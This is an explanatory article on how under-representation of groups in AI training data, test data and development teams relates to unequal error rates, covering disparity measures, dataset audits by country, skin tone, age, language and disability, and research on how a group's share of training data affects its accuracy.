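# Under-represented groups in AI data and development teams, and unequal performance

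## What does it mean for a group to be under-represented in an AI system?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems that identify faces, read medical scans, transcribe speech or rank job applicants make more mistakes for some groups of people than for others. A group here is a set of people who share a characteristic such as sex, skin tone, age, language, disability or place. An intersectional group, such as Black women, shares two or more characteristics. When researchers measure a system's results separately for each group and find a difference, they call it a performance disparity.

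When an AI system gives some people worse results, a common explanation is that too few people like them were in the data it learned from or on the team that built it. This is a representation gap, which means that the data or team includes too few people from a group, or too little of the variety within it, relative to the people the system will affect. The explanation is only sometimes right, and judging when it is requires a few terms from machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs derive their rules from examples.

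### Training, testing and two kinds of error

To build a spam filter, developers start with thousands of emails that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. Most of these become the training data. A program, called the model, adjusts its internal numbers until its classifications of the training emails mostly match the human ones. The developers hold back the remaining emails as test data and use them at the end to check how well the filter works on mail that wasn't used to train it. The European Union's AI Act makes the same distinction in its definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which say that testing data are used for "an independent evaluation" of the system.

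Test results reliably indicate how a system will perform in real use only if the test data resemble the data from real use, which is not guaranteed. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) therefore distinguishes the development population, whose data are used for training and testing, from the use population, on whom the finished system operates.

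The finished filter gives every new email a score, roughly the probability that it is spam, and somebody has to choose the score above which an email goes to the spam folder. Google's developer page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses this example to distinguish two kinds of mistake, false positives (legitimate emails in the spam folder) and false negatives (spam emails in the inbox).

Suppose 200 of 1,000 incoming emails are spam. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter might miss 20 of the 200 spam messages, a false negative rate of 10%, and misfile 16 of the 800 legitimate ones, a false positive rate of 2%. With the threshold at 0.9, it might miss 50 spam messages (25%) and misfile only 4 legitimate ones (0.5%). The higher threshold produces more mistakes in total, 54 compared with 36, but many people would still prefer it because losing a job offer is worse than seeing an unwanted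 advertisement.

Both rates can differ between groups even though the threshold is the same for everyone. If nearly all the training emails were in English, the filter may give high scores to legitimate messages in Portuguese because they look unlike the legitimate mail it learned from. People who write in Portuguese would then lose more mail than other users.

### Three meanings of "representative"

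The obvious remedy is to make the data representative, which can mean different things. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the dispute over the word to the 1890s, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed replacing full counts of a population with an "approximate miniature" of it. Three of the meanings matter for AI. Data can match the proportions of the population, so that a group with 5% of the population supplies 5% of the examples. They can contain enough examples of the group for a model to learn from, or for a tester to measure an error rate. And they can cover the variety within the group, including differences in dialect, age and how a disease shows itself.

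A dataset can match the population's proportions and still contain too few examples of a small group. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a proportional test set of 2,000 people includes only 20 of its members, and each mistake among them changes the group's measured error rate by five percentage points. A test set of 200,000 people with the same proportions would include 2,000 members of the group, which is enough for most purposes.

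The same difficulty arises in training. Suresh and Guttag point out that a model will probably be less robust for a group that makes up 5% of the population, even if the sample matches the population exactly. Than (2026) argues mathematically in *No-Free-Fairness* that this can happen even with flawless data and a task for which a perfect rule exists, because a finite sample contains few members of a rare group, and their behaviour is harder to learn. The argument concerns the worst case over all possible tasks, so it doesn't predict that any particular small group will fare badly.

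A proportional sample can also fail to cover a group's variety, and some routine technical choices make this worse. *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) examines systems that describe each person by a list of features and drop the features that few people in the population report. Members of the majority group kept 93.5% of their features on average, compared with 70.8% for members of a small minority group. For example, if a group makes up 5% of the population and 30% of its members share a feature that no one else has, only 1.5% of the population has that feature, so a 2% cut-off removes it.

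Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, consider a program that has to detect hate speech in Portuguese all over the world. A random sample of social media posts would be overwhelmingly in Brazilian Portuguese, and would largely miss how usage differs elsewhere. For example, "bicha" means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil. Taking equal numbers of posts from each country would help, but if hateful posts from Mozambique are hard to find, the Mozambican part of the sample may be full of near-duplicates. Counting each scarce post several times, a common statistical correction, doesn't help much because copies add no new expressions. If European Portuguese had ten times as many hateful phrases as Brazilian Portuguese, good coverage could require ten times as many examples from Portugal as from Brazil, even though Portugal is far smaller.

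In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) tested how much the results depend on which meaning of representation is chosen. They used US census data from California, where 62.2% of the people in the data were White and 0.9% were Native American, and trained simple models to predict income, each on a sample of 31,306 people. One kind of sample matched the population by age, sex and race, so it would include about 280 Native Americans. Another favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics, to cover the whole range.

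The proportional sample gave a lower overall error than the coverage sample, 0.7915 against 0.8321 on the measure they used. But it also gave a larger disparity between White and Native American people in predicted incomes, 0.2401 against 0.1637. Sampling for coverage therefore raised overall error by about 5% and reduced that disparity by about a third. A smaller disparity in predicted incomes does not prove that the predictions are better, since real incomes differ too. A second measure, which takes actual income into account, also fell, from 0.0017 to 0.0010, though both values are tiny. A different method of sampling for coverage also raised error and reduced disparity, but by much less.

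An opinion poll should still aim for proportion, because it estimates one figure for a whole population. A system that must work for each person in that population also needs sufficient numbers of examples and coverage. Dataset builders already seem to lean towards coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard looked at 108 papers that introduced datasets at a 2021 machine learning conference. They found that 66 appealed to coverage, 15 appealed to the idea of a miniature of the population, and ten called their data representative without justifying it.

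### Averages, differences and ratios

Suppose a system makes one decision about each of 10,000 users. Group A has 9,000 users and an error rate of 2%, which gives 180 errors. Group B has the other 1,000 users and an error rate of 12%, which gives 120 errors. The overall error rate is 3%, or 300 errors. If the developer publishes only that accurate average, readers can't tell that group B has a tenth of the users but two fifths of the errors.

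Trying to improve the average also encourages a team to do the wrong work. Halving A's error rate would remove 90 errors and halving B's would remove 60, so the team would improve the average more by focusing on A, the group the system already serves well.

There are two usual ways to express the disparity itself. The difference is 12% minus 2%, or 10 percentage points. The ratio is 12% divided by 2%, so B's error rate is 6 times A's. Now imagine a later version of the system that is much better for everybody:

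| Version | Group A | Group B | All users | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% (180 errors) | 12% (120 errors) | 3% | 10 points | 6 |
| Later | 0.2% (18 errors) | 2% (20 errors) | 0.38% | 1.8 points | 10 |

The disparity has shrunk to less than a fifth of what it was when measured as a difference, but it has grown when measured as a ratio. Both calculations are correct. The difference is how many extra mistakes members of B suffer, and the ratio compares the risk to a member of B with the risk to a member of A. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* explains that doubling everyone's risk changes the difference but not the ratio, while adding the same amount to everyone's risk changes the ratio but not the difference.

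Public health researchers have long faced this problem. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* (Kirkby, Antiporta and colleagues, 2024) compared the shares of urban and rural children who had received no dose of a basic vaccine. The ratio of the two shares was similar in Egypt and Angola, but the difference between them was half a percentage point in Egypt and 32.1 points in Angola. A health minister would be unlikely to treat those gaps as equally serious.

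The ratio also depends on whether one counts failures or successes. In the first version of the system above, the error rate is 2% for A and 12% for B, so B's is 6 times A's. The system is right for 98% of A and 88% of B, a ratio of about 1.1. A company could report either ratio, but the difference is 10 percentage points either way.

Than nonetheless prefers ratios, because a small difference can conceal a large relative harm where errors are rare. If A's error rate is 0.1% and B's is 1.1%, the difference is only one percentage point, but members of B face eleven times the risk. Than concedes that a ratio between two negligible rates may be mostly chance, and so sets a floor below which relative comparisons don't count. The sensible practice is to give both measures, along with the overall figure and each group's share of the population, and to flag any result that comes from a small sample,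 as Bergen, Kirkby and colleagues (2025) recommend for health statistics in *Writing about health inequality*.

### Where a group can be missing

In *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman (2025) ask, "Representation in what?" The question needs an answer in each case, because having too few members of a group in the training data, the test data or the development team would cause different kinds of harm.

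Having too few examples from a group in the training data can make the model itself perform worse for that group, because it has to extrapolate from other people's data.

A shortage of images or records from a group in the test data hides a model's faults without changing the model. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020) reports that darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in one set of face photographs that developers used for testing and 4.4% in another. A program could have failed on every one of those women in the second set and still scored over 95%. Developers who see such a score have no reason to look for a fault, so the harm done by a shortage in the training data can continue.

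The team's influence is less direct because it would have to work through decisions about which problem to solve, where to collect data, which groups to test, and which mistakes to treat as urgent. Bergman and colleagues observe that tests tend to include the communities their makers had in mind. Chasalow and Levy report a related argument that people from affected communities often know how a system will behave in practice, and that designers who leave them out will underrate the harm. They also caution that sharing a characteristic with a group is not the same as being able to protect its interests, and that a lawyer from outside the group may sometimes do that better. These arguments make it plausible that a team's composition affects the system, but only measurement can show whether it does and by how much.

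### A disparity is not proof of a shortage

Suresh and Guttag describe a hypothetical engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. A colleague whose program rates job candidates finds that it gives women unfairly low ratings. He also adds more data on women, but the ratings don't improve. His program was trained on the ratings of human assessors who had marked women down, and the new data had the same bias. Wrong labels and faulty measuring instruments can cause disparities regardless of how many people from each group are in the data.

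*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which removing some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data left one common measure of fairness mostly unchanged. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) likewise finds that a group's share of the training data is crucial in some cases and irrelevant in others.

Vethman and colleagues found both patterns in health records from Lifelines, a study of 167,729 people in the north of the Netherlands. They trained models to predict heart and vascular disease several years ahead, varying one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the size of the training set and the proportion of people who fell ill constant. For people over 50, predictions improved as their share rose to about half, then levelled off. The models also performed differently for men and women, and for people with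 and without higher education, but those differences changed little as the groups' shares varied.

The researchers wanted to run the same test for ethnicity but could not, because Lifelines included too few non-Western migrants to show whether their under-representation made any difference. They made up 1.3% of participants, compared with nearly 15% of the Dutch population.

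## Who is missing from the data, and how do they come to be left out?

The Lifelines researchers knew that migrants were scarce in their data because the study had recorded where participants came from. Many datasets that AI developers use have no such records. Auditors have inferred who is in them from clues such as web addresses, hospital names and pixel colour, so the accuracy of their counts depends on how reliable those clues are.

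### Countries and US states

Developers have often trained object-recognition programs on ImageNet and Open Images, two large public collections of labelled photographs from the web. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, estimated which countries the photographs came from, using nearby text and information about each web address. Of the photographs they could place, about 45% in ImageNet and 32% in Open Images came from the United States. China supplied 1% of each collection and India about 2%.

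The researchers could determine where only about 2 million of the 9 million photographs in Open Images were taken, and a smaller share of those in ImageNet. Missing locations are unlikely to explain the imbalance, though. India has more than a sixth of the world's people. For its share of Open Images to match, photographs from India would have to be about ten times as common among those with unknown locations as among those with known ones.

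Medical data can be just as lopsided within one country. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, searched five years of medical papers for studies that trained AI systems on US patients to perform diagnostic tasks. They found 74 studies, and in 56 they could identify where at least one group of patients came from. California appeared in 22 of the 56, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14, while 34 states appeared in none. Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020) adds that 71% of the studies used patients from at least one of those three states, and 60% used patients only from those states. The three states have about a fifth of the US population.

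More recent counts are worldwide. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, a review from August 2026, found that about 75% of public collections of abdominal CT scans come from the United States, Canada and Europe. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) covers a later stage, when hospitals and clinics tried out finished systems on patients. Of the 164 studies that gave a location, 47 drew their patients from China, 31 from the United States and none from a low-income country.

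### Skin tone and age

Dermatologists often use the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types, from I (the lightest) to VI (the darkest). *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2021) examined 21 open collections containing 106,950 images. Only three of the collections gave skin types, covering 2,436 images. Ten of those images showed type V skin and one showed type VI.

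The public collections have since grown about tenfold. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, combined 29 of them, totalling 1,135,082 images. Very few images were labelled with a skin type, so the researchers trained a model on those that were to estimate the rest. By that estimate, types V and VI make up 5.8% of the images, compared with 43.8% of dermatology patients worldwide. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias in Skin Cancer* (2026) judged skin type more simply, from the colour of the skin pixels in 17,728 images from one large archive, and put 7.94% of them in the two darkest types.

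Many of these archives exist to help doctors detect skin cancer, which is more common in people with light skin, so some imbalance is to be expected. But Gröger and colleagues also found that the range of diseases shown on light skin keeps growing as new collections appear, while the range shown on dark skin has stayed close to zero.

Children are also scarce in public medical image collections. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 180 public collections of X-rays, ultrasound images and other scans. In the 117 that gave enough information about age, 4,558 of 489,743 patients were children, or 0.9%. By comparison, children account for about 4% of the scans in seven US health systems. The shortage varies greatly by type of image. For every image of a child, there are about six of adults in ultrasound, but 2,456 in photographs of the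 back of the eye.

### Languages

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly copies a large part of the web, and many developers train language models on the text. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares the languages people speak with the languages of those pages and of the datasets that developers share on the website Hugging Face.

| Language | Share of the world's speakers | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of Hugging Face data |
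|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 42.1% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Spanish | 6.8% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Arabic | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| German | 1.6% | 5.7% | 0.3% |

The last column leaves out multilingual datasets, which hold another 35% of the data. German has about 21 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic.

A language can have plenty of text and still lack other things that developers need. Persian accounted for 0.7% of Common Crawl's pages in July 2026, slightly more than Arabic. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) therefore argues that raw text is not the language's main problem, and asks whether labelled examples and tests have kept pace. Many smaller languages have much less. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index of resources for 8,168 languages, finds that about 41% of those in the lowest class of an earlier ranking have traditional documentation but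 no digital resources, and 12% have neither.

Counting text by region can hide this shortage. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) audited a large public collection of web text and found that gaps in its coverage of some regions closed once the full English portion was included. But for the Caribbean, Oceania and Middle Africa, at most 5% of the text was in the regions' own main languages other than English. A model trained on this collection could learn a lot about those places without learning to serve people there in their own languages.

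### Counting people whom nobody labelled

An auditor can count a group directly only if somebody recorded who belongs to it. In the collections that Wen and colleagues reviewed, 104,514 images had no recorded skin type, so the number showing type V or VI skin could have been anything from 11 to 104,525. The upper figure is implausible, but it isn't safe to extrapolate from the labelled images, because they all came from three collections made in Brazil and Portugal. Larger collections from Spain, Austria, Australia and the United States gave no skin types.

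*Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a 2025 review of 390 studies of clinical AI, found that about 84% did not report patients' ethnicity and 31% did not report their gender.

Auditors can estimate the missing labels, as Gröger and colleagues did, but small errors can distort the estimated share of a rare group. Suppose that 5% of the images in a collection show dark skin, and a program correctly identifies 90% of those but wrongly labels 3% of the others as dark. It will report a share of 7.35% (4.5% correctly labelled plus 2.85% wrongly labelled), nearly one and a half times the true share. Gröger and colleagues checked their model on 150 cases with five dermatologists, who agreed with the model more than they agreed with one another. Errors of this size could move the 5.8% figure by a few points, but they couldn't explain the gap between 5.8% and 43.8%.

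Other estimates are cruder. When a study didn't report patients' race, Chen and colleagues inferred it from the patients' country, which would tend to count Black patients in a British study as White.

In text data, a group may go uncounted because the program that identifies languages can't recognize the group's language. Common Crawl uses a program that can identify 160 languages, out of more than 7,000 in the world. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) explain in *FineWeb2* that when such a program has no label for a language, developers end up discarding the text or filing it under another language. The resulting statistics can't show whether a language is missing from the web or only from the program's labels.

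Incomplete catalogues can also make a shortage of data look worse than it is. *Beyond Catalogue Counts* (2026) found that two major catalogues listed no datasets for 118 of the 200 most widely spoken languages. It cautions that some of these languages may have unlisted datasets.

### How people come to be left out

Researchers often use the data that is easiest to get. Becker's Hospital Review's *Bulk of clinical AI systems’ data comes from just 3 states* reports that many clinical AI researchers work at prestigious hospitals on the US coasts and can use those hospitals' records. Kaushal described the sources as "the Stanfords and UCSFs and Mass Generals." Images on the web are also easy to get, but some groups are under-represented there too. *Representation of Psoriasis on the Web for Patients With Skin of Color* examined 2,341 photographs of the skin disease psoriasis on Google Images,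 Instagram and three other sites, and only 5.2% showed dark skin. Training images gathered from those sites would have the same imbalance.

The same shortage then spreads as projects reuse datasets. Erdman and colleagues surveyed 46 medical imaging papers from one conference and found that 37 used public data. Combining datasets does little for a group that is missing from nearly all of them. The makers of MedSAM, a general-purpose model for medical images, combined 26 public datasets, but Erdman and colleagues estimate that these included only about 14 children among 8,508 patients.

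Other people are left out because they never reach the places where data are collected. Wen and colleagues found that all the images taken for clinical care or research came from specialist dermatology departments, so someone who couldn't see a specialist couldn't appear in them. People with poor internet connections also have fewer chances to leave text, speech or photographs online. NRHA, an American rural health organisation, reports that rural areas of the United States lag behind cities in high-speed internet access, and that coverage is especially low in Tribal and remote areas.

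Gröger and colleagues' figure of 43.8% refers to people who saw a doctor, so lack of access to doctors can't fully explain the shortage of images of dark skin. Nearly all the datasets they examined came from North America, Western Europe and Australia. Doctors elsewhere saw patients with dark skin, but few images of them reached a public collection.

Filters remove some people's data after it has been collected. Developers often clean web text with a blocklist, which discards any page containing certain words. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a widely used collection of English text from Common Crawl, including the text its blocklists had removed. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2024) cites that audit as evidence that text datasets leave out the perspectives of marginalised groups. This can happen because a blocklist matches words regardless of their meaning. A list containing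 "bicha" would discard pages from Portugal that use it to mean a queue, as well as pages from Brazil that use it as an insult. If speakers of one dialect use a listed word more often in ordinary conversation, their dialect will lose more text.

Filters that look neutral can have the same effect. Programs that identify languages attach a confidence score to each page, and developers discard pages that score below some threshold. Penedo and colleagues trained models on text selected with different thresholds and found that the best thresholds were above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian but about 0.3 for Swahili. An earlier collection, mC4, used 0.7 for every language, which probably excluded useful Swahili text.

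Consent and privacy rules that protect patients also affect who appears in the data. Wen and colleagues note that researchers may leave out faces and recognisable tattoos to keep images anonymous. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* lists stricter consent requirements and privacy concerns among the reasons hospitals don't collect or share more scans of children.

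People can also be left out because access to the dataset that includes them is restricted. Besides the 21 open collections, Wen and colleagues found eight that required a fee, an agreement or formal approval. These eight held at least 63,687 images, 59,809 of them from South Korea. The only open collection made entirely in Asia offered 240 full-size images. A developer who used only open data would therefore have missed nearly all of the Korean patients.

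Many of these gaps persist because closing them takes money and work, and the groups with the least data can be the hardest to add. Langlotz told Stanford HAI that Stanford had released more free diagnostic datasets than any other centre, but that the work was costly and other hospitals would need help to contribute. Recording details such as skin type takes further time and approvals. Penedo and colleagues point out that it isn't feasible to design a separate cleaning process by hand for each of thousands of languages. Díaz and colleagues add that existing tools favour English and Western data, so auditing other material probably takes more effort.

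People can also be in the data but be impossible to identify as a group because the records have no category for them. The Commonwealth Fund (2026), a health research foundation, combined some racial and ethnic categories in its report on US states to obtain large enough samples. Chen and colleagues sorted patients into Black, White, Asian and multiracial, which left no separate category for Native American patients. Dataset makers sometimes delete this kind of information, as Erdman and colleagues found in eight datasets that reused public data but left out the patients' ages.

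### Why disability is the hardest case

Disabled people face most of these obstacles at once. *The Limits of Representation* (2026), a Verfassungsblog essay by the human rights scholar Philippa Duell-Piening, starts from the definition in human rights law, under which disability arises when a long-term impairment interacts with barriers in a person's surroundings. Researchers often use health records as a substitute, but these describe the impairment and may not mention the barriers. A deaf person might easily use a text chatbot but be unable to use a voice assistant, so a single tick-box for disability reveals little about whether a given system will work for someone.

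A quota for disabled people doesn't ensure that the data includes the disabilities that affect how well a system works. Suppose a company records 10,000 people to train a speech recogniser and reserves 1,000 places for disabled people. It could fill those places with wheelchair users and people with poor eyesight whose speech is like anyone else's, and meet its quota without recording anyone who stammers or whose speech has changed after a stroke. If it divided the places equally among 50 kinds of disability, each would get 20 people, before any allowance for differences in age, sex or language. Many of those places would still go to people whose disability doesn't affect their speech. A better sample would be based on how people's speech varies, and a system that detects pedestrians would need a different sample.

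Including people in the data may not be enough either. Duell-Piening quotes a 2019 warning by Guo and colleagues that AI techniques may overlook disabled people as outliers, meaning cases so unusual that a program treats them as noise. Some groups also need kinds of data that hardly exist. The website inclusivedesign.ca gives the example of Mexican and Jamaican Sign Language, which have few resources for developers.

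The features that make a disabled person's data valuable can also identify them. Removing names may not help if only one person in a town has a particular combination of impairment, age and migration history. DHInsights (2026) reports research in which attackers tried to work out whether a given patient's record was in a model's training data. The risk was often higher for people from under-represented groups because their records were more distinctive. Disabled people may have good reasons to withhold information, and those who do will be missing from any dataset that respects their choice.

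Duell-Piening concludes that regulators shouldn't assume that more disability data will correct AI bias, and that disabled people should keep control over what they disclose. The United Nations committee that monitors disability rights has mostly favoured collecting more data to address discrimination. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a survey can reveal discrimination by counting disabled people in broad categories, whereas a speech recogniser needs detailed examples of how particular people speak. Duell-Piening's essay makes a strong case that broad categories won't supply those examples, but it doesn't show that collecting such examples from willing speakers would fail. It also mentions the researcher Wald's proposal to rely on personalisation, so that a system adapts to an individual instead of assigning them to a class.

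## How does a group's share of the training data affect accuracy for that group?

Developers usually train a model to minimize its average error on the training examples. Every example counts equally, so a group that supplies 90% of them has nine times as much influence as a group that supplies 10%. How much this harms the smaller group depends on whether a single model can suit both groups.

### One rule for two groups

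Suppose a clinic's program recommends treatment for anyone whose blood test result is above a cutoff. The best cutoff is 50 for group A and 60 for group B, but the program must use one cutoff for everyone. Each group's loss, a measure of how badly the program serves that group, is the squared distance between the program's cutoff and the group's best cutoff. Group A supplies 90% of the training data and group B supplies 10%.

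| Cutoff | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 51 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| 55 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Training would produce 51, which gives the lowest average loss over all patients. If a developer counted the two groups equally, the result would be 55, with a loss of 25 for each group. B's loss would fall sharply, but A's would rise from 1 to 25 and the average over all patients from 9 to 25. Someone has to decide whether the improvement for B justifies those increases.

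Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't help. A million patients would still give a cutoff of 51, because B's share would still be 10%. If the developer measured loss by plain distance instead of squared distance, the cutoff with the lowest average loss would be exactly 50, and B would have no influence on it.

### Too few examples to learn from

A more flexible program could avoid the compromise by using a separate cutoff for each group, if the records identify each patient's group. It would still have to estimate B's cutoff from B's patients. Suppose each patient's record gives an estimate of the right cutoff for their group, with a standard deviation of 10, and the program averages these estimates within each group. Its expected loss for each group is then 100 divided by the number of patients from that group.

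With 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B, the expected losses are 0.11 for A and 1 for B. With 18 patients from A and 2 from B, the expected losses are 5.6 and 50. B makes up 10% of the patients in both cases, so its problem here is its small number of patients, and more data in the same proportions would solve it.

Giving more weight to patients from B helps only when both groups share one cutoff. Counting each of them nine times moves that cutoff from 51 to 55. If each group has its own cutoff, the extra weight has no effect because B's average reading stays the same.

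Large neural networks can behave like the program with two cutoffs. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but it mostly disappeared after many more passes through the data, because the networks could then classify every training picture correctly and had no mistakes left to trade off. A common technique that penalises large internal values brought some of the effect back.

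Giving rare groups extra weight can still change the order in which a network learns. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without the weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 of training but couldn't tell the rare ones apart until step 183. With extra weight on the rare digits, it improved on all four together and had made balanced progress by step 70. In a simplified mathematical version of the network, training led to the same final result with or without the weights. A developer who trains without the weights and stops early could therefore stop before the network has learned the rare categories.

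Developers can also discard examples from the larger group until the groups are the same size. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) recommends reweighting for small models, because it makes better use of the data, and discarding examples for very large models, where reweighting may fail. The experiments with cats, dogs and digits used categories of images rather than groups of people, but the same reasoning should apply to any examples that a network can memorise.

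### A scaling law for groups

Most real models fall somewhere between the two clinics, and a group may benefit from other people's data as well as its own. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula, or scaling law, that allows for both:

loss for a group ≈ a/G^p + b/N^q + c

G is the number of training examples from the group, and N is the total number across all groups. The exponents p and q set how quickly each kind of data reduces the loss, and c is a floor that more data can't lower. As an illustration, this example uses a = 2, b = 1, c = 0.05 and 0.5 for both exponents, which means dividing by square roots.

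| Examples from the group (G) | All examples (N) | Own-data term | All-data term | Floor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.260 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.160 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.255 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.071 |

Replacing 300 of the other examples with examples from the group reduces the group's loss by 0.1, while adding 30,000 examples from other people reduces it by only 0.005. In the last row, most of the remaining loss is the floor, which might exist because the photographs are too blurred to show the disease. A better camera might lower the floor, but adding photographs that are just as blurred wouldn't.

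How much a group's accuracy depends on its own data and how much on the total amount of data varies from task to task. If the groups don't differ in any way that matters for the prediction, a is zero and only the total matters. If developers train a separate model for each group, b is zero and data from other groups doesn't affect that group's accuracy.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets. In one, a network sorted pictures of two groups, animals and vehicles, by whether the subject moves by air or by land. The exponent for animals was 0.47, so quadrupling the number of animal pictures would nearly halve the own-data term. In US census data on income, the exponent for women was 0.018, so quadrupling the number of women would reduce that term by only 2.5%. In a collection of skin images, pictures of patients under 55 did little to improve accuracy for older patients, but pictures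 of older patients improved accuracy for younger ones.

The formula also implies that over-representing a small group can lower the average loss across the whole population. In the clinic with two cutoffs and 1,000 patients, a 90/10 split gives an average loss of 0.20. Taking 750 patients from A and 250 from B lowers it to 0.16, because B gains a lot from 150 more patients and A loses little. Rolf and colleagues prove that if groups differ only in size, any group with less than an equal share of the population should supply at least its population share of the data. Over-representing B wouldn't help in the clinic with one cutoff, where any departure from 90/10 raises the average loss.

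Fitting the law to a small pilot sample gives estimates too unstable to rely on when deciding how many people to recruit from each group. Rolf and colleagues tested this with reviews of history and fantasy books, looking for the mix that would minimize loss for whichever genre fared worse. They drew ten random pilot samples, each with 2,500 reviews per genre. For a new training set of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4%. For 40,000 reviews, it ranged from 0.002% to 82%. Averaged over the ten trials, the recommended shares still gave better results for the worse-off genre than equal or proportional shares did.

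The constants are unstable because many different combinations of them can fit the same results. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* refitted the law to chest X-rays of men and women, and one constant came out at about 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746. The law is a good description of how data can help a group, but its constants are too unstable to use for setting a quota.

Rolf and colleagues also ran simpler experiments, which give firmer results. They kept the training set the same size and varied each group's share from none to all. Overall loss on the air-or-land task rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the pictures. On skin images, it rose when less than 20% came from patients aged 55 and over. Between those extremes, overall loss hardly changed, even though the losses for the separate groups could change considerably. A developer could therefore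 often choose a better split for the smaller group while barely increasing overall loss.

More data can even make a model perform worse, which the law doesn't allow for. Of 16,965 skin images in one training set, 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. Rolf and colleagues tested models on images from the other studies and measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. The AUC was 0.890 with the large study in the training data and 0.905 without it.

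### When a group's share makes no difference

In the Dutch health records described earlier, a group's share of the training data mattered for people over 50 but hardly at all for men and women. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (December 2025) investigates why, using four datasets: coloured handwritten digits, which the model had to classify as odd or even; chest X-rays, some showing fluid around the lungs; images of benign and malignant skin lesions; and online comments, some toxic.

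The researchers first trained a model on a random part of each dataset. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 11 new sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They ran each version nine times and drew the straight line that best fitted balanced accuracy against share. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases.

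The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that a group's accuracy was about 14 percentage points higher when it supplied all the fine-tuning data than when it supplied none. These are some of the results from fine-tuning the whole model, averaged over the two groups in each pair:

| Data | Groups | Accuracy slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Men and women | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays | Patients under and over 60 | 0.009 |
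| Chest X-rays | Front and side views | 0.034 |
| Skin images | Men and women | 0.058 |
| Skin images | Different source collections | 0.129 |
| Online comments | With and without a mention of gender | 0.023 |
| Online comments | With and without a mention of sexual orientation | 0.094 |

When the researchers split the same data at random, where the true slope should be zero, they got slopes between -0.010 and 0.008, so the first two rows may show no effect. The results also depend on how much of the model they retrained. When they retrained only its last layer, the slope for men and women in skin images fell from 0.058 to 0.004.

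The researchers tested three common explanations for why some groups are more sensitive than others to their share of the training data: the group was scarce in the original data, the model initially performed worse on it, or positive cases were unusually rare or common in it. None of these explanations held consistently. For example, patients with medical devices visible on their X-rays were scarce in the original data, but adding more of their images barely improved the results for them.

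Some of the explanations had partial support, though. Poor initial accuracy correlated with sensitivity in the X-rays and the comments, and an imbalance between positive and negative cases correlated with it in the comments. Scarcity had no statistically significant correlation with sensitivity in any of the three real-world datasets.

### The latent separation hypothesis

The study proposes a different explanation, the latent separation hypothesis. Before a neural network reaches a decision, it turns each image or text into a long list of numbers, called its latent representation. If the lists for sick men and sick women are similar, and so are the lists for healthy men and healthy women, whatever the model learns from men also works for women. If the lists for men and women are very different, the model needs examples from both.

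A model can tell odd digits from even ones without using colour, so the red and green digits in the experiment had similar representations. But it has to recognise the digits' shapes, and the gap between the representations of digits below 5 and those of the rest was about twice the gap between red and green. As the hypothesis predicts, a model fine-tuned only on red digits did about as well on green ones, while a model fine-tuned only on digits below 5 did much worse on the others. The pairs of groups were alike in size, initial accuracy and proportion of even digits, so the three rival explanations could not account for the difference.

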